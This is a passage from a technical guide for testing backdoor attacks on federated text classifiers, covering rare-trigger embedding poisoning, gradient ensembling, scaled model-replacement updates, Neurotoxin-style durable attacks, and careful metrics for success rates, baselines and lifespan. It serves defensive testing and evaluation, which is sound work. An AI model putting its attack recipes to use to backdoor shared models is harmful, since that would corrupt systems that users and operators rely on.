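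Yoo and Kwak adapted the method to federated learning. After its normal training, their malicious client freezes everything except the trigger's embedding, $w_{trg}$, and looks for the value that minimises the backdoor loss:

$$w_{trg}^{*} = \underset{w_{trg}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'; w_{trg}),\, y'\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is a text from the client's dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its true label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. Inserting the trigger into $x$ gives $x'$, and $y'$ is the target label. This objective has no clean loss because ordinary texts do not contain the trigger and the client has already finished its normal training.

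Their argument about averaging follows the toy example. For each honest client $i$, the update to a rare trigger's embedding is close to zero:

$$L_t^i(trg) - G_{t-1}(trg) \approx 0$$

Each client receives the shared model $G_{t-1}$ and trains it locally. Client $i$'s trained model is $L_t^i$, so its change is $L_t^i - G_{t-1}$. With plain FedAvg and $m$ equally weighted clients, the trigger's embedding in the shared model moves by about $1/m$ of the malicious client's change, in nearly the same direction.

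A comparison in Yoo and Kwak's experiments on 20 Newsgroups supports this argument. When the malicious client poisoned the entire embedding matrix instead of only the trigger's rows, clean accuracy dropped significantly and the backdoor became weaker. They infer that the backdoor then relied partly on other words' embeddings, which the averaging disturbed. Poisoning only the rare embeddings left clean accuracy virtually unchanged from runs without an attack.

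In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word embeddings made up 94% of the weights in a next-word predictor, and participants updated only the embeddings of words in their own data. Backdoors in this model didn't suddenly lose accuracy after the attack, as those in their image classifier did. Backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner than those with unusual ones.

How fast the backdoor grows also depends on the server's rule. Yoo and Kwak's server used momentum, which carried 90% of each round's movement into the next. In the toy example, suppose the poisoned client takes part only once and the nine honest clients leave the weight of "cf" unchanged. Under plain FedAvg, the weight moves to −0.8 and stays there. With the standard form of momentum, it moves by a further −0.72 in the second round, −0.65 in the third, and so on. After $k$ rounds the total is $-8(1-0.9^k)$, the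 same as when the client poisons every round under plain FedAvg. A single poisoned update would flip the toy review by round 5.

A tester can adapt the method to a suffix trigger by placing the word at the end of every text instead of at a random position. The method relies on the assumption that honest clients barely change the trigger's embedding, which the tester can check by measuring how much each one changes it. If those changes are not close to zero, either the word is too common for the assumption to hold or the training software is altering unused embeddings.

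### Gradient ensembling

Even if the trigger's embedding survives averaging, the layers that process it keep changing. Yoo and Kwak address this with gradient ensembling, which trains the embedding to work with several versions of the model at once. The malicious client keeps shared models from earlier rounds in which it took part. For each version, it calculates the gradient, which indicates how to move the embedding to reduce the backdoor loss. It then updates the embedding using an average of these gradients, with more weight on recent versions. Training on more versions should help the embedding work with the next one. The experiments always combined three gradients. According to the published algorithm, one comes from a saved shared model and two from the client's own model, before and after backdoor training.

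Gradient ensembling raised the final success rate in all five of Yoo and Kwak's main settings. It added 2.8 to 9.7 percentage points on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.9 and 5.4 points on SST-2, where the simpler method already succeeded more than 90% of the time. A tester working with a two-label sentiment classifier can therefore start with the simpler method and add ensembling if the backdoor keeps weakening between the attacker's rounds.

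The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, PFedBA, which adjusts the trigger so that the gradients for the backdoor resemble those for the main task. This gives the attacker more freedom than a test with one fixed trigger word.

### Model replacement

An attacker who controls the client's software can also enlarge the update before sending it, so that the server's averaging shrinks it back to the intended size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this method, called model replacement, after finding that averaging cancelled most of the effect of ordinary poisoned training. They write the server's rule as

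$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

where $n$ is the total number of clients, $m$ the number selected in the round and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the next shared model. Solving the equation for the attacker's contribution gives approximately

$$\widetilde{L}^{t+1} \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t$$

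The attacker multiplies the difference between the backdoored model and the current shared model by $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. After averaging, the new shared model is approximately the backdoored one. This approximation assumes that the honest clients' updates roughly cancel out, which they do more closely as the shared model nears the end of training. The factor was 100 in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, and would be 10 under plain FedAvg with ten equally weighted clients per round.

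In the toy example, the poisoned client would send a weight of −80 for "cf" instead of −8. Averaging this with the nine honest clients' zeros gives −8, so the review's score falls from +3 to −5 in a single round. This works even for a common word whose weight the honest clients reset to 0, but they would erase the backdoor in the next round unless the attacker took part again.

The enlarged update is easy to spot because multiplying every change in it by 10 makes it ten times as long as an honest update, if the two were about the same length before. A server that can see individual updates can measure their lengths and shrink or reject the long ones. In *BackFed*'s test on images, a cap on update length cut the success rate of a scaled, single-round attack from 99.4% to 0.0%. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from inspecting individual lengths, and the attacker can also shorten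 the update by choosing a smaller factor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy.

The trigger word also affects the length of the client's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the update needed to make a next-word predictor complete a sentence about pasta with "delicious". Its length was 53.3 when the preceding word was the very common "is", and 26.7 when it was the much rarer "tastes". Rare triggers may therefore make a scaled attack less visible, although this comparison involved next-word prediction rather than sentiment classification and tested only a few words.

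Model replacement has had mixed results on text classifiers. When Yoo and Kwak tried it with DistilBERT on 20 Newsgroups, the shared model learned neither the main task nor the backdoor. They suggest that attention-based models may be too sensitive for simple scaling. Sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation, because *BackFed* used model replacement on ALBERT, which is also attention-based, and reported success rates above 95% on tweets.

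The timing of the attacks may explain part of the difference. *BackFed* attacked a model that had already trained for 2,000 rounds, when honest updates are more likely to cancel out. Yoo and Kwak's run lasted only 50 rounds, so their honest clients were probably still making large changes in a common direction. The two experiments also differed in the number of malicious clients, the trigger and the number of labels, and neither tested the effect of timing separately. If model replacement fails early in a simulation, testers should retry it on a model that has finished most of its training before concluding that the system resists it.

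## Measuring whether the backdoor is there

To check for the backdoor, the tester compares the shared model's labels for unseen positive reviews with and without "cf" at the end, then repeats the comparison with a model that was never poisoned.

### The procedure in order

1. Before training, set aside a clean test set. No client may train on it, and the tester may not use it to choose the trigger or adjust the attack.
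2. Train two shared models, one with the poisoned client's false data and one without. Keep the starting weights, the division of reviews and the selection of clients the same, so that the poisoned text is the only difference.
3. Run the whole unaltered test set through both models to get their clean accuracy.
4. Take only the positive reviews and run each one through both models in three versions: unaltered, with "cf" at the end, and with a control word at the end. The control word should be about as rare as the trigger and appear nowhere in the training text. "Mn" would do if the tokeniser keeps it whole.
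5. Do this after every round, and save the prediction for each review as well as the totals.
6. Repeat everything with other random seeds, which change how the reviews are divided, which clients the server picks and the order in which they train.

For a model $f$ and a test set of $N$ reviews $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

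The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. If $P$ of the reviews are positive, the share that the model labels negative after the tester appends a suffix $s$ is

$$R(f,s) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i:\,y_i=\text{positive}}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+s)=\text{negative}\big]$$

$R$ is the attack success rate when the poisoned model classifies reviews with "cf" appended, and the attack-free baseline when the never-poisoned model classifies them. Without the suffix, $R$ is the model's ordinary error rate on positive reviews. Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, used the same ratio of positive reviews for a BERT classifier on SST-2.

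Suppose the poisoned model labels 8% of the positive reviews negative when they are unaltered, 10% when they end in "mn" and 95% when they end in "cf". If the never-poisoned model stays near 10% on all three versions, the attack has taught the poisoned model to associate "cf" in particular with the negative label. If the poisoned model also labels 95% of the reviews ending in "mn" negative, it has learned a broader rule, perhaps that any strange last word means negative.

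Clean accuracy can stay the same even when individual predictions change. Two models that each get 900 of 1,000 reviews right may disagree on as many as 200. Chen and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the share of clean texts on which the backdoored model gives the same label as a clean reference model. The tester can calculate it from the saved predictions.

### Correcting for the attack-free baseline

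In experiments on SST-2, Li and colleagues showed how high the baseline can be. They trained never-poisoned models and models with one poisoned client, and measured both with "cf" appended. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their results.

| System | Never poisoned | One poisoned client | Difference | Share of remaining reviews flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 clients, IID | 22.29% | 65.76% | 43.5 points | 55.9% |
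| 100 clients, non-IID | 11.03% | 63.74% | 52.7 points | 59.2% |
| 10 clients, IID | 42.11% | 100.00% | 57.9 points | 100% |
| 10 clients, non-IID | 25.45% | 100.00% | 74.6 points | 100% |

In the first row, the never-poisoned model already labelled 22.29% of the triggered reviews negative, which left 77.71% for the attack to flip. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{R_{\text{poisoned}}-R_{\text{baseline}}}{1-R_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{0.6576-0.2229}{1-0.2229} \approx 0.56$$

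The attack therefore flipped about 56% of the remaining reviews. In the raw figures, the attack looks slightly stronger on IID data than on non-IID data. The correction reverses that order, with 56% on IID data and 59% on non-IID data, but these figures are too close to rank on a test set of this size.

The formula assumes that the poisoned model also mislabels every review that the never-poisoned model mislabels. A tester who has saved the individual predictions doesn't need this assumption. They can take the triggered reviews that the never-poisoned model still labels positive and count how many of them the poisoned model labels negative.

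*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simpler measure, the poisoned model's success rate minus that of a never-poisoned model. Subtracting matters most for attacks that rewrite a whole text. When SST-2 reviews were rewritten in the style of poetry, a never-poisoned BERT model already gave the attacker's label to 79.45% of them, against 93.35% for the poisoned model. The difference is only 13.9 points, but the attack flipped 68% of the reviews that the never-poisoned model had not given that label. Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate either measure.

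Shen and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference in success rates, which can make a failed attack look like a weak success. In an image test by Li and colleagues, the success rate was 8.13% for the never-poisoned model and 5.95% for the model with a poisoned client. The absolute difference is 2.18 points even though the success rate fell, so testers should keep the minus sign.

Some published success rates cannot be corrected for the trigger's effect on an unpoisoned model. Sun reports a 100% success rate for a set of "natural" triggers that includes "kidding me!", and gives the model's accuracy before and after the attack, but no success rate for an unpoisoned model. An exclamation like that may carry sentiment of its own, so it may change the classification even without a backdoor.

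### Why the baseline may have been so high

Li and colleagues' baselines are unusually high for such a small change to the text. Shen and colleagues measured a baseline of only 8.92% on SST-2 when they inserted a simple trigger into the text given to a never-poisoned BERT model.

Ordinary mistakes explain only part of the gap. Li and colleagues' figures fit the public SST-2 development set (872 sentences, 444 of them positive) to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If that was their test set, the never-poisoned model in the ten-client IID system, with a clean accuracy of 90.71%, made 81 errors. Even if all 81 were on positive reviews, its error rate on those reviews would be 18%. With "cf" appended, it labelled 187 positive reviews negative, so the suffix must have changed the label of at least 106. In the non-IID system with 100 clients, ordinary errors could account for the whole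 baseline of 11.03%.

The most likely explanation is that "cf" itself made these models more likely to predict negative. Two letters after the final full stop are an odd way to end a review, and Shen and colleagues give unusual text as one reason why never-poisoned models misclassify triggered inputs, though they were discussing rewritten sentences. They also found that rewriting can change a text's true sentiment, but adding "cf" is unlikely to do that.

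Contamination is another possibility. The never-poisoned models started from a classifier trained on synthetic reviews, after Li and colleagues had left out those containing the trigger. If they missed a few, the classifier would have learned to treat "cf" as negative from the start, though there is no direct evidence that this happened.

A control word such as "mn" would help separate these explanations. If "mn" raised the error rate as much as "cf" did, the models were probably reacting to strange endings in general. If only "cf" raised it, the tester should search the training text for "cf" and try the word on the starting model before any federated training.

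### Counting the wrong reviews

Counting negative reviews can inflate the success rate. If Li and colleagues had added 428 negative reviews to their 444 positive ones, and the model had labelled all the negative ones correctly, the success rate would have risen from 65.76% to 82.6%.

*BITE* (2022) and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), two studies of text backdoors, also exclude texts that already have the target label. Chen and colleagues' formula has no such exclusion, and their published examples include a review that had the target label before they inserted the trigger. Including such texts can raise the measured rate, but less with five labels than with two. If a fifth of the texts already had the target label, a true rate of 90% would be measured as at most 92%.

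The attack's success rate can also depend on review length. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) points out that inserting a trigger once may not be enough to change the label of a long text. An average over all reviews can hide this, so the tester should check that truncation has not removed the appended trigger, then report success rates for short and long reviews separately.

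### How many reviews and how many runs

A success rate measured on a few dozen reviews is only a rough estimate. The Wilson interval shows how rough, and unlike the simplest textbook formula it still works when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ reviews, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

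Dai and Chen tested each trigger sentence on 300 reviews. If 285 of them receive the target label, the observed rate is 95% and the interval runs from 91.9% to 96.9%. With only 30 reviews, the interval extends down to 88.6% if all of them receive the target label and up to 11.4% if none do, so a tester who sees none cannot rule out a weak backdoor.

The same caution applies to clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' ten-client IID system, the poisoned model scored 91.39% and the never-poisoned one 90.71%. The difference is about six reviews out of 872, too few to suggest that poisoning improved the model.

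The Wilson interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test reviews. Another training run can produce a different model, and the only way to measure that variation is to repeat the training. Dai and Chen ran each setting five times and reported the average. Each run used the same 300 reviews, so treating the five runs as 1,500 separate reviews would give a margin of about one percentage point in either direction, which is too narrow.

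Yoo and Kwak ran five trials on 20 Newsgroups and ten on SST-2. In one 20 Newsgroups setting, the final success rate averaged 86.9% with a standard error of 4.3 points. For five trials, the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or roughly 75% to 99%. The trials varied enough that a single run could have been badly misleading. In one SST-2 setting, the average was 98.2% with a standard error of 0.9 points, which gives an interval from about 96% to the maximum of 100%.

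This spread depends partly on how the simulation schedules the attacker. In their main comparisons, Yoo and Kwak had the malicious client take part at fixed intervals, which made the results vary less between trials and the methods easier to compare. Random selection is closer to a real system, so it is better for testing what could happen in deployment, but it will probably need more runs.

### Success across rounds

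The success rate can rise when the poisoned client takes part and fall while it is absent, so the result depends on the round in which the tester measures it. Suppose it goes through these values over ten rounds:

96%, 90%, 82%, 74%, 66%, 58%, 51%, 45%, 40%, 36%

This backdoor would look weak if a tester reported the last round, but nearly perfect if they reported the best one. Yoo and Kwak argue for looking beyond the last round because client devices may not yet have received the newest shared model. An attacker can also do harm with a backdoor that works for only part of training.

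Their success ratio counts the rounds in which the backdoor exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$. Written as a share of all $T$ rounds, it is

$$\text{success ratio}(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{ASR}_t>\tau\big]$$

where $\text{ASR}_t$ is the attack success rate after round $t$. In the example, the ratio is 0.7 at a threshold of 50% and 0.3 at 80%. Yoo and Kwak plot it for a range of thresholds, which prevents a tester from picking the one that gives the most striking result.

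The threshold has to be above the attack-free baseline. With a threshold of 40%, the never-poisoned model that scored 42.11% would count as successfully attacked. The ratio also ignores the order of the rounds, so seven successful rounds in a row give the same ratio as seven scattered ones, and it depends on when the simulation stops. A plot of the success rate by round should therefore accompany the ratio, with the never-poisoned model on the same axes.

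### Near-miss triggers and other positions

A backdoor may also respond to text that only resembles its trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, using a BERT model trained on IMDB reviews. Their trigger was a long sentence, and they inserted shorter versions of it that a reviewer might write.

| Inserted sentence | Never-poisoned model | Backdoored model |
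|---|---:|---:|
| "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" (true trigger) | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

They call the success rate of such a near miss its false triggered rate. Strictly, it should come from ordinary texts that already contain the phrase, but a test set may have very few of these, and different phrases would occur in different texts. Yang, Lin and colleagues therefore insert each phrase into every clean text that does not have the target label. For the true trigger $T$, they average over the shorter versions $S$ that people might really use:

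$$\text{FTR}(T)=\underset{S\subset T}{\text{average}}\;\text{ASR}(S)$$

The tests used five shortened versions of the trigger sentence. The average false triggered rate for sentence triggers was 63.85% on IMDB, 55.23% on Amazon reviews and 72.02% on Yelp. A variant of the attack that also trained on incomplete triggers with correct labels reduced these rates to 8.35%, 4.11% and 5.50%. A sentence backdoor can therefore respond to incomplete triggers often or rarely, and a tester has to measure how often.

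The false triggered rate measures how often a near miss sets off the backdoor, but not how often ordinary users write that near miss. If one positive review in 200 contains a phrase with a false triggered rate of 94%, the backdoor accidentally mislabels at most 0.47% of positive reviews. Clean accuracy would barely change, even though a busy service might misjudge many reviews.

Counting how often the backdoor activates on ordinary text measures the combined effect. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that use software tools, tested 5,000 general queries for each setting. One-word triggers set off the backdoor by accident in 0.8% to 1.2% of queries, and combinations of two or more words did so in at most 0.3%. The lowest rate, 0.1%, is about five queries, so a test of a few hundred would probably have found no accidental activations.

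Yang, Lin and colleagues give no average rate for single rare words, because a single word has no shorter versions. Someone testing "cf" can try "cf." and "CF", other rare letter pairs, and longer strings that the tokeniser might split into pieces including "cf". The longer strings are a real risk, because some rude words in Yang, Lin and colleagues' data on toxic comments contained pieces identical to the trigger words.

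The tester should also put "cf" at the start and in the middle of the same reviews, since success at the end does not show whether the trigger works in other positions. None of these tests can show that a model has no backdoor, because they cover only the triggers the tester tried.

### What a report must state

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Classifier and text | Model, tokeniser, token limit, dataset and typical review length |
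| Federated system | Total clients, clients per round, how the server selects them, number of rounds, combining rule, IID or non-IID data |
| Attack | Trigger, position in training, target label, poisoning rate, number of poisoned clients, any enlargement of updates |
| Test reviews | Number of positive reviews, with negative ones excluded from the success rate |
| Clean accuracy | Poisoned and never-poisoned models, for positive and negative reviews separately |
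| Attack success rate | The raw percentage and the counts behind it, for short and long reviews |
| Attack-free baseline | The same trigger on the same reviews, from never-poisoned models at the same rounds |
| Control words | Each word and its rate on both models |
| Rounds | The success rate after every round, the final rate, and the success ratio with its thresholds |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for the test reviews and, separately, the number of training runs and the spread between them |
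| Near misses and positions | The phrases or words tried, where the tester placed them, and the rate for each |

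## How many poisoned clients it takes and how long the backdoor lasts

In the toy example with ten clients, the poisoned client took part in every round. In a larger system, the server picks it only occasionally, and honest clients continue training the model in the rounds between. A tester therefore has to choose how many clients the attacker controls and how often they take part, then keep the simulation running after the attacker stops.

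### How often a poisoned client takes part

If the attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of all clients and the server picks $m$ clients at random in each round, the average round includes $\varepsilon m$ poisoned clients. When that number is well below one, the expected gap between poisoned rounds is

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon m}$$

With 0.5% of clients poisoned and 10 picked per round, the formula gives 1/(0.005 × 10) = 20, or one poisoned round in 20. It is less accurate when a larger share of clients is poisoned, because some rounds then include several of them. If 10 of 200 clients are poisoned and the server picks 10 per round, the formula gives one poisoned round every 2 rounds, but the true average is one every 2.4 or so.

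Picking more clients per round shortens the gap between poisoned rounds but also dilutes each client's update. With 20 clients per round instead of 10, poisoned rounds come twice as often, but the poisoned client has half the weight in the average. A simulation should therefore match both the real system's number of clients per round and its gap between poisoned rounds.

Random selection also makes results vary between runs. If one client in 200 is poisoned and the server picks 10 per round for 100 rounds, it will pick the poisoned client five times on average. But in about one run in eight it will pick that client at most twice, and in another one in eight at least eight times. A tester who runs the simulation once could see a failed attack or an unusually strong one by chance.

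A simulation of 100 clients is also too small to poison exactly 0.5% of them, which would be half a client. Yoo and Kwak instead have one malicious client take part every 20 rounds, as often as a 0.5% share would on average. The alternative is to simulate 200 clients and poison one, which keeps the selection random.

Published experiments differ so much in when attackers take part that their results are hard to compare. *BackFed* describes some in which the attacker takes part in a single round with an enlarged update, some in which an attacker appears at fixed intervals, and some in which all the attackers take part continuously for a period. It also found that whether the malicious clients share one dataset greatly affects how well attacks that manipulate updates work, and also affects how long they last. Giving each malicious client its own data is more realistic when the attacker has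 compromised separate devices.

### Yoo and Kwak's success rates

The most detailed results for small shares of malicious clients come from Yoo and Kwak's attack on DistilBERT, which changes only the trigger word's embedding. They simulated 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round, and gave the malicious client as much data as an honest one. They set the malicious share at 0.5% for 100 rounds of training on SST-2 and at 1% for 50 rounds on 20 Newsgroups, so the attacker could expect to take part in five rounds in both cases.

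The table shows the success rate after the last round, with its standard error. A lower $\alpha$ means the mix of labels differs more between clients. The last column is calculated from the gains Yoo and Kwak report for gradient ensembling.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | $\alpha$ | Success rate with ensembling | Without ensembling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 0.5% | 5 | 98.2% ± 0.9 | 92.8% |
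| SST-2 | 0.5% | 10 | 99.1% ± 0.4 | 98.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1% | 1 | 98.4% ± 0.6 | 91.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1% | 5 | 92.4% ± 3.6 | 89.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1% | 10 | 86.9% ± 4.3 | 77.2% |

On 20 Newsgroups, the attack worked better when clients' data differed more. This pattern did not appear on SST-2, perhaps because success rates there were already close to 100%.

Yoo and Kwak then tried smaller shares of poisoned clients and trained for longer, with 200 rounds on SST-2 and 100 on 20 Newsgroups. On SST-2, the final success rate stayed above 90% even with 0.1% of clients poisoned. On 20 Newsgroups, they considered the backdoor adequate down to 0.3%.

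At 0.1%, the attacker took part once every 100 rounds on average, or only about twice in the whole SST-2 run. The server's momentum probably helped the attack, because it keeps moving the trigger's embedding after a poisoned round. Under plain FedAvg with ten clients per round, two poisoned updates would not be enough to flip the toy review, so the 0.1% result needs a separate test on any system that uses plain FedAvg.

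With gaps this long, the timing of the last poisoned round also affects the measured success rate. A rate measured just after that round reflects how well the attack worked, while one measured 99 rounds later also depends on how much of the backdoor survived. Testers should report how many rounds passed between the last poisoned round and the measurement.

Other tasks and attacks required malicious clients to participate more often. When Yoo and Kwak attacked a model that writes news headlines, the output exactly matched the attacker's chosen headline in 63% of cases with 3% of clients poisoned and in 85% with 5%. They attribute the need for more poisoned clients to the task, but this experiment also used plain FedAvg, which may have contributed. They also tested a distributed attack from image research, in which each malicious client trains on a different part of the trigger. The original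 experiments on that attack included attackers in every round or every second round. With one poisoned round in ten, the backdoor did not persist, and random client selection made the attack even less effective.

These success rates may also differ for a suffix, because Yoo and Kwak placed the trigger at random positions.

### Why backdoors fade

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain why the backdoor fades by considering a single weight that the attacker has changed. Honest clients may push that weight back whenever their own training uses it, so the chance that the change survives falls with every round.

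The toy classifier shows how much this depends on the rarity of the trigger word. Suppose the weight of "cf" stands at −8 when the attacker stops, and a share $q$ of honest clients have the word in their reviews. Those clients reset its weight to 0 and the others leave it unchanged, so after $k$ rounds the weight is on average

$$c_k = -8(1-q)^k$$

A review that scores +3 without the trigger word stays flipped as long as the word's weight is below −3. If one client in ten uses the word, the flip lasts 9 rounds. With one in 100 it lasts 97 rounds, and with one in 1,000 it lasts 980. A real backdoor can fade sooner, because honest clients also change the layers that process the word.

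In next-word prediction experiments by Zhang and colleagues, how long the backdoor lasted also depended on how long and how often the attacker took part. With one common set of trigger phrases, an ordinary backdoor stayed above 50% success for 11 rounds after a 40-round attack and for 55 rounds after a 100-round one. With another set, it lasted 17 rounds when the attacker took part in every round of the attack, but 11 when the attacker took part in every second round.

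Papers calculate a backdoor's lifespan, or how long it lasts, in different ways. Zhang and colleagues describe it in their text as the first round in which the success rate drops below a threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which the rate is above it. If the threshold is 60% and the rate drops below it in round 50, recovers in round 51 and falls for good after round 200, the lifespan could be reported as 50 or 200. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines lifespan from the first poisoned round but describes its results as rounds after the attack ended. Plotting the success rate by round and marking the end of the attack avoids the ambiguity.

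### Attacks designed to last

Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack places the backdoor in parameters that honest training seldom changes. They tested it on LSTM sentiment classifiers, using trigger sentences meant to make the model predict negative sentiment. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, they simulated 2,000 clients, and one of the ten selected in each of 80 attack rounds was malicious. The ordinary backdoor's success rate stayed above 60% for 278 rounds after the attack, and Neurotoxin's for 416. They describe this as roughly a doubling, but it is an increase of about 50%. On IMDB, Neurotoxin added little because the dataset was already easy to backdoor.

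Several details make the Sentiment140 lifespans hard to apply elsewhere. The classifier was only 63% accurate when the attack began, and was still improving long after it ended. Such a model makes many mistakes even without a backdoor, so the 60% threshold may not be far above the attack-free baseline. *BackFed* also criticises Neurotoxin's evaluation for using the same dataset to poison and test the model. If that applies to the sentiment experiments, the lifespans partly reflect how long the model retained particular texts.

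SDBA also avoids frequently changed parameters and confines the backdoor to selected layers. Choe and colleagues attacked the model after its normal training had finished, again with one malicious client among the ten selected in every attack round. On IMDB, SDBA's backdoor lasted longer than Neurotoxin's or an ordinary one. On Sentiment140, the model showed limited vulnerability to all three attacks. Choe and colleagues plot these sentiment results but give numerical lifespans only for next-word prediction, so the size of SDBA's advantage on reviews is uncertain.

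Both teams used LSTMs for sentiment classification, but their other experiments suggest that backdoors last longer in transformers. Choe and colleagues found that, in next-word prediction without defences, an ordinary backdoor in an LSTM fell below 3% success within 36 rounds. In GPT-2, a larger transformer, it had a lifespan of 355 rounds at a 50% threshold. Zhang and colleagues also found that backdoors in GPT-2 were harder to erase. Someone testing a transformer-based sentiment classifier should therefore not use LSTM lifespans to decide how many honest rounds to simulate.

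In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer on sentiment classification. They simulated 200 clients with 10 per round, and one malicious client took part every ten rounds for the first 100 rounds. On Yelp reviews with IID data, the attack's success rate approached 100% after a few poisoned updates, and the backdoor persisted through the rest of training. In a separate test with clients selected at random, having 5% malicious clients was enough for a high success rate on both Yelp and IMDB. Their attacker replaces words with rare ones at positions chosen for their influence on the prediction, which gives the attacker more freedom than a fixed suffix. Wang and colleagues also report a backdoor that lasted more than 1,000 rounds, but that experiment used images.

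The longest persistence result for a single short trigger comes from van der Meulen's student work at Delft, which used tweets. A malicious client took part in roughly every fourth round until van der Meulen stopped the attack after round 500. After another 1,000 rounds of honest training, the backdoor still succeeded about 70% of the time. The 70% figure fits the toy example's prediction that a rare trigger fades slowly, but it needs independent replication. The attack was up to 20 times more effective when it started close to the end of normal training.

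A backdoor may also fade quickly at first and then linger. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, success rates above 40% fell rapidly, but lower rates persisted for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent FedAvg setting, the rate never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. In a sentiment classifier, a remaining success rate of that size could be impossible to recognise as a backdoor without comparing the model with one that was never poisoned, since most of Li and colleagues' attack-free baselines were above 20%.

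### Realistic shares

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers who study poisoning assume far too many malicious clients. For the attacks the paper examined, researchers had assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to compromise 250 million Android devices to reach 25%.

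One paper proposes much lower limits on the share of clients an attacker could compromise in systems that run on large numbers of phones. An attacker who can only insert false data might reach 0.1% of clients, and one who breaks into devices and alters their updates might reach 0.01%. These limits are based on surveys and discussions among experts, not on counts of compromised devices. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they had experience with production systems but also an interest in making those systems appear secure.

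Shejwalkar and colleagues justify the lower limit mainly by cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and bypass their security, rent a network of hacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. Even 0.01% of a billion installations is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at that price. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and might need engineers to keep up with changes to the app. They add that such a team could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach more clients, but might then also control the server, which is a different threat.

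The next table compares these limits with the shares in text experiments. The gaps are calculated for random selection and, for the proposed limits, with 50 clients per round, the upper end of the range Shejwalkar and colleagues used for large systems.

| Setting | Poisoned share | Clients per round | Average gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *BackFed*, tweets | 10% | 50 | About five poisoned clients in every round |
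| Wang and colleagues, random selection | 5% | 10 | 2.4 rounds |
| Van der Meulen | 3% | 10 | 4 rounds |
| Yoo and Kwak, main SST-2 test | 0.5% | 10 | 20 rounds |
| Yoo and Kwak, smallest share on SST-2 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 rounds |
| Proposed limit for false data | 0.1% | 50 | 20 rounds |
| Proposed limit for altered updates | 0.01% | 50 | 200 rounds |

A simulated attack can be unrealistic even when the simulation has many clients. *BackFed* split its tweets among 660,120 clients, one for each user, but its attacker controlled 10% of them, or about 66,000 accounts. With 50 clients per round, the server would pick any single account about once in 13,200 rounds. An attacker with one account would have about a 2% chance of being picked during *BackFed*'s 300 attack rounds.

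Zhang and colleagues object that Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly studied untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs. This is a serious limitation for testing suffix backdoors, because an untargeted attacker has to overcome honest training on ordinary text, while a backdoor attacker can use a word that honest clients almost never see. Results showing that a small share of poisoned clients barely reduces overall accuracy are therefore weak evidence about how the model classifies text containing the trigger word "cf".

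Even untargeted attacks sometimes did damage with a small share of clients. With plain averaging, altered updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on a handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 73.4%, while false data from 0.1% of clients reduced it only to 81.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider plain averaging highly robust because training converged with high accuracy and simple defences reduced the damage further.

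However, the backdoor experiments do not fully answer the objection about realism. Yoo and Kwak's 0.1% share of malicious clients is within the proposed limit for attacks that use false data, but their attacker alters the update, and the limit for that is ten times lower. At the lower limit, with 10 clients per round, one round in 1,000 would be poisoned. Yoo and Kwak acknowledge that full control of a client is a strong assumption and that the malicious share could be much smaller in systems with more than 10,000 clients.

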